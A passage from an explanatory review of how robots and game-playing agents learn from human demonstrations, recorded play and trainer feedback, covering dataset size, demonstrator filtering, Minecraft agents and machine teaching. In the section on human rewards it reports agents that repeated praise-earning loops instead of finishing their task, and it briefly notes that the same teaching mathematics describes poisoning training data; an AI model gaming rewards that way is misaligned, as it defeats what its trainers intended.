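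On 655 reconstructed videos, these changes raised the success rate from 25% with the best earlier method to 71%. Holding the object at the start accounted for most of the gain. The test was fairly lenient, since the object's average error had to stay below 10 centimetres and about 29 degrees. The method produced 500 motions that passed human checks. The team replayed ten of them on a real robot, including whisking, pouring and hammering, after aligning the starting positions by hand. These replays show that a real robot can perform such motions, but not that a policy trained on them would still work if somebody moved the object.

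Usable video is also scarce. Paliwal and colleagues took 2,000 ten-second clips from a dataset already filtered for hands touching objects, and only 83, less than 14 minutes of video, passed their quality checks. Their method assumes objects are rigid, so it can't handle hinged parts, and it reconstructs only the hand and one object, so it can't account for obstacles.

### How many demonstrations

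Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how success at one task depends on the amount of data. A small robot arm, with parts costing a few hundred dollars, had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. One operator recorded the demonstrations with a leader arm, at an average of 17 seconds each. Cowling trained four policies on sets of 12 to 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones, and scored 1,340 attempts.

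Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned to control the robot from these demonstrations alone. ACT predicts the next 100 actions at once, and Diffusion Policy turns random noise into a sequence of actions step by step. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action models that had already been trained on data from other robots, with π0.5 trained on far more of it. Cowling fine-tuned the part of both of these models that produces actions.

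| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

Pretraining helped π0.5 most when data was scarce. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 got its gripper around the ball in 27 of 40 attempts, while ACT did so in 6 of 60. With 25 or 50 demonstrations, ACT usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it rarely failed at either step. With 25 or more, π0.5 nearly always reached the ball, and it mostly failed when grasping it.

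It is less clear whether more data had stopped helping π0.5. Cowling trained each type of policy for a fixed number of steps, so with 200 demonstrations π0.5 saw each frame only about twice. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on more than three times as many training samples, and its success rate kept rising up to 100 demonstrations, though on different tasks. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations could also be due to chance. The fine-tuning method mattered more than the amount of data. When Cowling trained only small add-on matrices, amounting to 0.07% of the model, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts.

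SmolVLA did worse after 50 demonstrations mainly because it often failed to start moving. The recordings typically began with 2.8 seconds in which the operator stayed still, and SmolVLA never moved in 94 of 200 attempts. When it did move, it succeeded 66% of the time with 50 demonstrations and 71% with 200. Diffusion Policy at first failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the opening pauses from its training data, it failed to start in 15 of 150, and the table gives these later results. Diffusion Policy did worse at 100 demonstrations mostly because one training run failed all 20 of its attempts.

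For a simple task in a fixed setting, reasonable first guesses are 25 demonstrations for a strong pretrained policy and 100 for one trained from scratch. Recording 100 demonstrations of this length takes less than half an hour, plus time to reset the scene. A robot that has to work in new places needs varied demonstrations more than repeated ones. Three people in Chi and colleagues' team recorded 1,400 demonstrations of the cup task in 12 person-hours, using 15 different cups in 30 places. The resulting policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts in two new places. A policy trained on 305 demonstrations from one laboratory never succeeded there or even moved towards the cup. The larger dataset had more demonstrations as well as more variety, but 305 had been enough for a perfect score in the laboratory.

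### Choosing demonstrators and filtering their recordings

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator with 300 from six operators of mixed skill. The tasks and data are known as robomimic. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a rod, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 78.7% of the time with the single operator's data and 52.7% with the larger mixed set. A policy with a memory of recent observations narrowed the gap, succeeding 84.0% of the time with the single operator's data and 78.0% with the mixed set.

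Whether poor demonstrations helped also depended on whether the policy had memory. Starting from 100 demonstrations by the two best operators, Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 by the two worst. The success rate of plain cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, while that of the policy with memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. Adding 100 by the two middling operators instead raised the latter to 74.0%, which is hardly better. One skilled operator is therefore a good choice for a small dataset, but a team with a capable policy has reason to test less skilled demonstrations before discarding them.

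*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) compared several ways of filtering the mixed robomimic data with random selections of the same size and with the full set. On the nut task, Diffusion Policy succeeded 79.7% of the time when trained on all 300 demonstrations, 76.5% with the shortest 150 and 70.7% with a random 150. Short demonstrations were better than average, but no filter significantly beat using all the data. One filter meant to preserve diversity did much worse than random selection, with a success rate of 41.7% against 62.5% when each chose 75 demonstrations. Of its 75, 51 came from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled.

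Filters based on the robot's own results may work better. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and trained a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. They then used the classifier to filter the demonstrations. This raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points over training on all of them. They targeted data containing strategies that work for a person but not reliably for the robot, which may explain why they gained so much more than Xu and colleagues did.

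*CUPID* (2025) instead estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success. Xu and colleagues' version of this method reached 82.0% with 225 demonstrations in their tests, too close to the full-data result to be a clear improvement. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports gains of up to 30% on a real robot from a related method, but these are gains over other filters. The safest default is to keep every successful demonstration and adopt a filter only if it beats both the full set and a random selection.

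### A collection checklist

- Vary the starting positions, objects, backgrounds and lighting over the range the robot will meet. Cowling tested in light about half as bright as in the recordings. In that light, five Diffusion Policy models started moving in 2 of 50 attempts, compared with 16 of 50 in brighter light.
- Agree on one way of doing the task. If half the operators turn a cup clockwise and half anticlockwise, a policy that averages their actions will hardly turn it. Diffusion Policy can represent both options, but it then has only half the examples of each.
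- Start moving as soon as the recording begins, or cut the pause afterwards. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) also recommends removing long pauses before ranking demonstrations, because standing still is so predictable that it can distort the ranking.
- Record recoveries. For a dish-washing task, Chi and colleagues included demonstrations in which more ketchup landed on the plate and the person washed it again, and the trained robot did the same. People can add more recoveries later by taking over while the policy runs.
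- Label failed attempts and keep them out of the data for cloning. They may help to train a success detector, but learning directly from them is harder. Mandlekar and colleagues recorded one success and one deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. Two methods that learn from recorded rewards reached only 44.7% and 6.0%, while plain cloning of the same mixture reached 64.0%.
- Reserve some objects and places for testing, as Chi and colleagues did with two cups and two locations, and plan for enough attempts. When Cowling tested the same model twice on the same ten layouts, the scores differed by two successes on average, so ten attempts can't separate two similar policies.

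## Learning from recorded human game play

People record far more video game play than any robotics team could collect in demonstrations, and most do it without being asked. Some recordings contain every action the player took, while others show only the screen, and an agent can learn different things from each.

### Logs and video

A game log lists the players' actions in order. A developer can use it to reconstruct the situation before each action, then train a policy on the situation-action pairs by behaviour cloning. Online platforms hold large collections of logs for chess, Go and StarCraft, and both AlphaGo and AlphaStar were first trained on such logs. Few other games have collections this large.

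Video of game play is much more plentiful than recordings that include the player's key presses and mouse clicks. An agent can learn how the game behaves from video alone by predicting each frame from the earlier ones, but to copy the player, it also needs the actions. Developers can pay people to play with software that records their key presses, estimate the actions from changes on the screen, or look for videos that happen to display them. *Pixels to Play* (2025) describes another method, common in robotics, in which a network learns its own codes for whatever changes between frames. A policy learns to predict these codes, and a later training step translates them into real commands.

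### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft using a small amount of gameplay that people were paid to record and a large amount of web video. Minecraft players gather materials from a randomly generated world of blocks and make them into tools. The agent's hardest goal was to make a diamond pickaxe. A player needs wood for a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, then stone, then a furnace to smelt iron, and then an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. This usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

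The agent used the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person, which makes random exploration impractical. To collect a single log of wood, the agent must hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that presses the button with probability 1/2 at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

Baker and colleagues paid people $20 an hour for recorded play and used 1,962 hours of it to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that estimates which action the player took at each moment of a video. This task is easier than a policy's because the model can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If the inventory screen is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player has pressed E. A policy would have to predict from the earlier frames alone that the player was about to open it. On recordings it had not seen, the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy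 and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well. In a later test, the benefit of more labelled play levelled off at about 100 hours, which would have cost $2,000.

The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video through a web search. They wanted only the standard "survival" mode, without channel logos or a picture of the player's face in the corner. They paid workers to sort 8,800 sample images, trained a classifier on the sorted images, and used it to select about 70,000 hours of video. The inverse dynamics model then labelled every frame of the selected video with an action.

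Behaviour cloning on the labelled video took nine days on 720 graphics processors. The resulting policy could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make crafting tables, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Smaller policies made no tables unless they were trained on more than 5,000 hours of data. Baker and colleagues then continued cloning on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of new games, after which the policy made 2.5 times as many tables. When they instead used 420 hours of paid players building houses, the policy also made wooden and stone tools.

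The final stage was reinforcement learning in ten-minute games. The agent received a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe, with larger rewards for later items. The team compared several starting points:

| Starting policy | KL penalty | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Cloned from 70,000 hours | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
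| The same, then cloned from early-game video | Yes | Every item, including the diamond pickaxe |
| The same, then cloned from early-game video | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. An agent trained without learning from human play first never learned to collect logs reliably, even though it also received a reward for every item, so the intermediate rewards were not enough on their own. After learning from human play, the best agent still needed about 1.4 million games of practice, equivalent to more than 26 years of continuous play. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

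The agent reached diamonds only when trained with a KL penalty, also used in AlphaStar, for departing from the cloned policy. Without the penalty, it got no further than crafting tables. The videos included players smelting iron, so the cloned policy may have had some ability to do it, but at first the agent never had the materials. Without the penalty, it probably lost such skills while learning to chop wood, before they could earn a reward. The penalty also guided exploration by making the agent act like a person, instead of at random, when no action looked better than another.

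*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) later showed that an agent, Dreamer 3, could find diamonds without human data. Dreamer 3 learned to predict how the game would respond and used those predictions to improve its policy. It had simpler controls, with single actions for crafting, so the result does not overturn Baker and colleagues' finding for an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

### Practising inside a learned simulation

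The next version of Dreamer learned Minecraft from recorded human play, without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a *world model*, a network that predicts the next frames of the game from the previous frames and the player's actions. They then trained it to predict the rewards and the recorded players' actions, and the action predictions gave them a cloned policy. Finally, they trained the policy inside the world model with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for departing from the clone. Each run started from a recorded situation, and the world model generated what followed.

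Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. According to Murphy, it learned from about 2,500 hours of play from the Video PreTraining project, recorded with the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues say they used 100 times less data than the earlier project. This is about right for the 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues collected for that project, but the 70,000 hours used for behavioral cloning were only about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4's data.

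Dreamer 4 learned how the game works and acquired its first policy from recorded human play, then improved that policy through imagined practice in its world model. Training the world model required actions for only a small part of the video, so developers can use unlabelled recordings to teach an agent how a game works instead of estimating the missing actions. The method suits robots, for which practice with a half-trained policy can be dangerous, but the agent can only practise what the world model predicts accurately.

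### An open model trained on 8,300 hours of play

Minecraft agents learn one game, but in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on more than 40, including Doom, Fortnite and Need for Speed. They paid experienced players to record over 8,300 hours of play, or about 600 million frames, each paired with the player's keyboard and mouse actions. People also took control when a trained policy got stuck, and these corrections made up less than 1% of the data. The policy learned only from this human play, without reinforcement learning. The team released the recordings, the code and four models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, all of which run at 20 frames per second or more on a consumer graphics card.

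The policy takes its own previous actions as input along with the screen, which makes its play look more human because it holds keys down for a natural length of time. But it can also use those actions to predict the next one while ignoring the screen. If a player holds a key for one second, the recording contains the same action 20 times, and a policy that always repeats the last action will be right about 95% of the time. Such a policy will have a low loss without having learned when to release the key.

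Yue and colleagues first studied this kind of error in an artificial driving task. The driver should brake when there is an obstacle, but the input also includes a light that shows whether the brake was on a moment ago. Obstacles last for several frames, so the light usually coincides with braking. They measured causal reasoning as

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

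A policy that brakes with probability 0.99 in the first situation and 0.01 in the second scores 4.6, and one that is equally likely to brake in both scores 0. Networks with more layers learned to ignore the light sooner.

Nobody has a complete list of the right reasons for each action in a commercial game. Yue and colleagues replaced about half the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the actions unchanged, and used the KL divergence to measure how much the policy's predictions changed. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and 0.37 if, for example, the probability of firing drops from 0.9 to 0.5. A higher score means that the policy relies more on the screen and less on its previous actions. Scores rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset.

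The score shows that larger models use the images more, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The models could still be using the wrong part of the image, as Pomerleau's van did when it steered by a ditch. The scores also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit their training data.

Size made less difference to play. The largest model completed a lap of a simple hovercraft course in 36.8 seconds on average and the smallest in 41.1, while their scores in a simple shooting game were nearly equal, at 26.6 and 25.3. People who watched videos of the models in four commercial games preferred the larger ones. The paper describes the best model as competitive with human players, but these tests compare the models only with one another. In a maze in the game Quake, the models often failed to press all three buttons that open the exit. Cloning barely penalises this mistake,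 because walking past a button looks almost the same as expert play. Adding the instruction "press the red button" made success much more likely.

More data lowered the loss predictably. For the largest model, each doubling of the recordings cut the gap between the loss and its estimated minimum by about 15%. The team also used Baker and colleagues' method to label about ten times as much web video with an inverse dynamics model, then trained a 600-million-parameter model on that video before training it on the paid recordings. The added video lowered the loss substantially, but viewers did not significantly prefer the model's play. Unlike most of Baker and colleagues' comparisons, this one started with thousands of hours of accurately labelled play, so web video may help most where such recordings are scarce.

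### Reading actions from the screen

Some players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with each button lighting up as they press it. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of these videos. Their software finds the controller by comparing the picture with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. In tests against real recordings, it read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. The team covered the controller before training the policy so that the policy could not learn to read the player's inputs from it.

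A policy was cloned from the 40,000 hours of play that remained after filtering, which covered more than 1,000 games. It too learned only from human play. A test of whether its skills carried over left one game out of training, then trained the policy further on 30 hours of that game. In a 3D action game, it completed 52% more combat tasks, 25% more navigation tasks and 5% more game-specific tasks than a policy trained on those 30 hours alone. These are relative gains, so a 52% improvement could mean that the success rate rose from 25% to 38%. The policy sees only the current frame, so it reacts quickly but can't plan ahead.

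### Adding or replacing human play

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent built on Gemini, a general-purpose model, that follows spoken or written instructions in 3D games. It learns from both human play and its own, but recordings of people playing make up most of its training data (SIMA Team, 2025). In an unfamiliar game, it can keep learning without more human play. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. A similar arrangement made smaller models worse in the GameBoyWorlds experiments, so the results probably depend on how well the models choose tasks and judge success.

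Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used no human recordings in *Game2Player*. They had an AI agent adapt 568 web games so that software could measure progress directly from the game state. Another agent wrote programs that played the games using information such as object positions, and a vision-language model played from screenshots. The programs supplied 87.7% of the training examples, partly because they could record 22 times as many steps per hour. The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to play from the screen, giving more weight to actions that came just before progress.

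With 307 hours of this play, the model's average progress through tasks in 50 unfamiliar games rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. The gain came from self-generated play, although the models that produced it had learned from human text and images. The method also requires software to read each game's internal state, which is easier to arrange for a small web game than for a commercial one.

### What game records leave out

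The people who upload their play are not a random sample of players. Magne and colleagues' 71,000 hours came from 818 people, an average of 87 hours each. Controller displays first became popular among speedrunners, who try to finish a game as quickly as possible and often skip large parts of it. Casual players now use them too, but keyboard players remain rare in the data. Recording everyone on a server avoids this bias but also captures weak play. Pearce and Zhu's *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) used 95 hours of play from public servers and added a smaller set of clean expert demonstrations.

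Popular games and early levels take up much of the data. Fifteen games account for more than a third of NitroGen's 40,000 hours, and action role-playing games make up over a third. Pretraining gave an average gain of 25% on a new action role-playing game, but only 10% on a new game viewed from above, a less common type. Early levels are recorded more often than later ones because many players stop before the end of a game. Baker and colleagues added to this imbalance because many of their search terms were for beginners' guides and first episodes.

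People who upload gameplay videos often cut out waiting, repeated failures and dull journeys, so the videos may give an agent few examples of how to recover from a mistake. A cut can also lead an inverse dynamics model to predict the wrong action, because no key press caused the sudden change of scene. Baker and colleagues excluded videos described as time-lapses because the actions no longer match the speed of the game.

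Developers also remove material, especially moments when the player does nothing. The paid Minecraft players were idle in 35% of frames, but early cloned policies were often idle in 95%. Baker and colleagues therefore deleted the idle frames, and Magne and colleagues discarded every segment in which the player was active less than half the time. Some waiting has a purpose, such as letting a furnace finish, and an agent can't learn to wait from data that excludes such pauses. Baker and colleagues later found that deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than deleting every idle frame.

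Recording also changes the images a policy learns from. Yue and colleagues' policy did well on compressed video but worse in the live game, where the images were uncompressed. It also chose different actions depending on which of two programs resized the images, even though the results looked identical. The team reduced the problem by using the same resizing program in training and in the live game, and by randomly varying the images' colour, blur and position during training.

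Finally, people take time to react. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) examined how this delay affects the recordings that agents learn from. If an enemy appears and the player fires a quarter of a second later, a recording at 20 frames per second pairs the first five frames showing the enemy with not firing. A policy that takes one frame at a time as input therefore gets contradictory examples, while one with a memory can learn to wait as long as the player did. The controller and display add a further small delay. A developer can compensate by moving all the actions a few frames earlier, but this puts actions the player timed in advance, such as a jump, too early. It is therefore worth testing several shifts and keeping the one that leads to the best play, which may not be the one with the lowest prediction loss.

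## Human trainers as teachers

Most people whose games end up in a training set were only playing, but someone who trains an agent on purpose can choose which situations to demonstrate and when to give a reward. Good choices can greatly reduce the number of examples an agent needs, but people rarely make them without advice.

### Two meanings of machine teaching

Researchers use the term *machine teaching* for two different activities. For the computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu, it is an optimisation problem. The teacher knows what the learner should end up with, knows how the learner works, and looks for the cheapest set of examples that will get it there. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe this as choosing the training data D that minimises

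TeachingRisk(θ) + η × TeachingCost(D),

where θ is the model the learner produces from D. The risk measures how far that model falls short of the target, the cost is often just the number of examples, and η sets how much the cost matters. A teacher who knows the answer may still need examples to convey it. A geologist can't copy the ability to classify rocks into a student's head, but can pick informative rocks to show. The same mathematics describes an attacker who alters training data to make a system misbehave.

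At Microsoft, machine teaching meant helping people who know a subject, but not machine learning, to build models. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, compare this to programming, where engineers split a large problem into small parts that they can test separately. A simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs can't learn the rule "A or B, but not both". But if the teacher first trains a small model to recognise "both A and B" and adds its output as a third input, the classifier can use A + B − 2 × (both), which is 1 when exactly one is true and 0 otherwise.

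Microsoft applied the idea to reinforcement learning through Bonsai, a company it had bought. An expert wrote a "lesson plan" for a task, such as recalibrating a factory machine, and the agent then practised in simulation. Microsoft's *Machine teaching* compares this to letting a child hit a baseball off a stand before pitching to them. The article includes no measured comparison, but the Generals.io agent, which had to start with the bases close together, provides some evidence that such lessons help.

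### The fewest examples that teach a rule

Suppose a game character has a health score from 1 to 1,000 and should retreat at 370 or below and attack above that. A teacher can show two examples, "retreat at 370" and "attack at 371", and no other cut-off fits both. A learner that chooses which scores to query can start with 500 and halve the remaining range with each answer, so it needs about ten queries, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A learner that receives random examples needs on the order of a thousand. Zhu and colleagues make the same comparison and note that two examples are enough no matter how fine the scale is.

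The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the smallest number of examples needed to eliminate every other rule the learner might consider. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, define the teaching dimension of a family of rules as the number needed for its hardest rule. Theteaching dimension of the family of cut-off rules is two.

In behaviour cloning, a few demonstrations can in principle settle what to do in thousands of situations. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, use a game with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. Leaving out the empty board, there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 boards. The player should pick the diamond with the most edges, and the rightmost one if there is a tie. The learner gives each slot the score

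w₁ × (slot number) + w₂ × (number of edges)

and picks the slot with the highest score, so it only needs to find suitable weights. The teacher first shows a board with the best diamond in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer in slot 6, and picks slot 1. This is the right choice only if one extra edge outweighs five places to the right, so w₂ > 5w₁. The teacher then shows a board with two equally good diamonds and picks the one on the right, which requires w₁ > 0. Any weights that meet both conditions give the correct choice on all 15,624 boards.

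The two boards are enough because this learner can represent only very simple rules and the teacher knows their form. A neural network could fit both boards and still follow a different rule on other boards. Even for simple learners, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Bharti and colleagues therefore also give a faster method that repeatedly picks the demonstration that rules out the most remaining alternatives, though the resulting set may be somewhat larger than necessary.

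A teacher who is wrong about the learner can also choose the wrong examples. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line from one point (x, y) as xy / (x² + λ), where λ pulls the estimate towards zero. A teacher who wants a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1 will show the point (1, 2), which exaggerates the slope to offset that pull. If λ is really 2, the learner estimates a slope of 2/3.

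### Demonstrations that pin down a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with many possible reward functions, and a good demonstration rules out as many wrong ones as possible. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is at the top left, the cell next to it is grey and the others are white. Starting from the top right, the demonstrator goes down and around the grey cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, this detour is worthwhile only if the penalty for the grey cell is at least 2.54 times the penalty for a white one. Starting from the bottom right, the demonstrator also avoids the grey cell, but the white route is no longer than the grey one, so this demonstration shows only that grey is no better than white.

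The learner can therefore learn everything it needs from one demonstration that starts in the top-right cell. If each demonstration started at random in one of the five cells other than the goal, it would take five demonstrations on average to get one that starts there.

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced a method for choosing such demonstrations automatically. Under the true reward, each demonstrated action must have an expected return at least as high as the alternatives, which rules out some rewards. The method draws random candidate rewards, counts how many remain possible, and adds the demonstration that reduces this number the most. Brown and Niekum found that it often stops too early. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the true reward must make their returns exactly equal. Almost no random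 candidate does, so the count falls to zero even if the learner still knows little about the rest of the task.

Their own method avoids the random candidates. It computes the best policy for the true reward and lists the inequalities that a reward must satisfy for that policy to be best. It deletes any inequality that follows from the others, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most remaining inequalities until none are left. In 20 random 9-by-9 grids, this took 17.2 demonstrated actions on average and less than a second of computing. The learner then chose wrongly in 0.7% of cells. Cakmak and Lopes's method stopped after 8.5 actions, even with ten million random candidates and nearly three hours of computing, and the learner chose wrongly in 18.6% of cells.

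Brown and Niekum also compared the teacher's choices with random demonstrations and with demonstrations the learner requested, using 100 random 10-by-10 grids. When the learner asked for demonstrations where it was least certain what to do, it ended up doing no better than with random ones. Asking for them where a mistake might be most serious worked better in later rounds and came close to matching the teacher's choices.

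The method requires the true reward and the best policy, and a team that has both hardly needs demonstrations. Its practical value is in showing what makes a demonstration informative. In the grid, the useful demonstration starts where the demonstrator has to give up a shorter route to respect the goal.

### How people use rewards

A trainer can also watch the agent and reward or punish what it does. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible situations. Participants could give feedback only as a number between −1 and 1, which they could link to an object by clicking on it. Sophie used *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each situation s and updates the estimate after every reward.

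The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people also used them as hints. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a suggestion to use it next. Sophie's algorithm treated these suggestions as rewards for what the robot had already done. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly. They may have wanted to encourage it, or they may have thought it ignored punishment because its behaviour didn't visibly change. All but one participant succeeded in teaching the task despite these habits.

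Generous rewards can keep an agent from finishing its task if it tries to maximise their total. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, describe earlier work in which people tried to teach agents to follow a trail across a 3-by-3 grid. The agents often found loops that earned more praise than punishment and repeated them instead of finishing the trail.

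People also judge an action partly by how the agent behaved before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight through the green cells, took a needlessly long way around them, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the long way. Feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50, averaged +9.8 from people whose dog had walked through the green cells, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the long way, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route.

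MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that an algorithm should treat feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which depends on the agent's current policy as well as the action. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 once it nearly always takes the best. A trainer can therefore praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it later. Praise for a good action should also fade as the agent adopts it, because its advantage falls towards zero.

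The COACH algorithm changes the policy in proportion to a human trainer's feedback, making an action more probable after praise and less probable after criticism. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so COACH applies feedback to an earlier action and can spread it over several. Researchers used COACH to train five behaviours on a real robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. TAMER, an earlier algorithm, treats feedback as a fixed rating of the action, and could unlearn a good behaviour when the trainer stopped praising it.

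The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but the average feedback doesn't closely match the advantage. A dog that keeps taking the long way is doing no worse than usual, so its step has an advantage of about zero, yet the people training this dog gave the harshest feedback. Their feedback did not differ significantly from that of the people training the good dog. People may also punish an agent for failing to improve.

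Chuang and colleagues tested which kinds of learner people find easiest to train. They recruited 791 people online and excluded 42. Each participant trained three virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to walk towards the door from every tile, but it started beside the door, so the trainer had to drive it away before teaching it to come back. Training stopped after 40 steps, whereas the best possible teacher needs 11 on average.

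Some dogs used Q-learning, with different discount factors γ. Others ignored future rewards and added up or averaged the feedback for each action on each tile. In half of the conditions, trainers could also preview how a reward would change the dog's preferences.

| Learner | Success with preview | Success without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
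| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Adds up feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with a learner that responded almost entirely to their latest message. The Q-learning dogs updated the value of an action by

Q ← 0.1 × Q + 0.9 × (reward + γ × value of the next tile).

If an action has a value of 0.9 and the trainer gives the maximum punishment of −1, the value falls to −0.81 when the discount factor γ is 0. When γ is 0.9 and the next tile is also worth 0.9, the value falls only to −0.08, and the trainer may wonder why the punishment had so little effect. The dogs that added up or averaged feedback probably did poorly because the trainer had to encourage them to move left and then reverse that lesson, and the earlier feedback still counted. Showing trainers a preview slightly reduced the number of steps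 in successful training but did not significantly change the success rate.

Chuang and colleagues proved that a teacher with full knowledge of the learner could train all these versions equally fast, and they attribute the differences to what people assume about learners. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while participants could only give rewards between −1 and 1. Some learners may therefore have been harder to train because participants couldn't give them strong enough rewards.

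### Showing a task and doing it

People demonstrate a task differently when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues compared people's behaviour with a mathematical model of a demonstrator who wants to reveal the reward. A NeurIPS reviewer describes the tests as two simple navigation experiments. According to Chuang and colleagues, people took only the necessary actions when they had to do a task, but added unnecessary, informative actions when they had to show someone how to do it.

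A learner that doesn't distinguish teaching a task from simply doing it can learn the trainer's extra teaching actions as part of the task. For example, a trainer might swing a robot's arm in a wide arc around a glass to show that the arm must not touch it. A cloned policy will copy the arc. Inverse reinforcement learning may assign low reward to all the space near the glass, so the robot might avoid a narrow gap that is safe.

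An algorithm can take the trainer's intention into account. Brown and Niekum adapted inverse reinforcement learning to favour rewards under which the demonstrations are both good behaviour and informative examples. For each possible reward, their method compares the actual demonstrations with those a good teacher would have given, and lowers the reward's probability if the actual ones are much more or less informative. In one example, a row of cells has three colours. If black were the best colour, a good teacher would have walked the whole row from left to right, so a shorter demonstration makes that reward less likely. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, the method needed fewer well-chosen demonstrations than a standard one.

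These inferences are wrong if the person was only doing the task. A player may never open a certain door because the game was going well without it, but a learner that assumes careful teaching could take this as evidence that nothing useful is behind the door. Brown and Niekum's method has a setting for how strongly to assume that the demonstrator is teaching, and setting it to zero gives the standard method. Zero is the sensible choice for recorded game play, and a higher value suits demonstrations by people who know they are teaching.

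### Whether guidance improves teaching

People don't naturally choose the most informative examples. Cakmak and Thomaz describe a study by Khan and colleagues in which people used examples to teach where a cut-off lies in a range. Most began with examples from the two ends, and nobody chose the two next to the cut-off. Starting with easy cases may help a human pupil, but it gives a simple algorithm little information.

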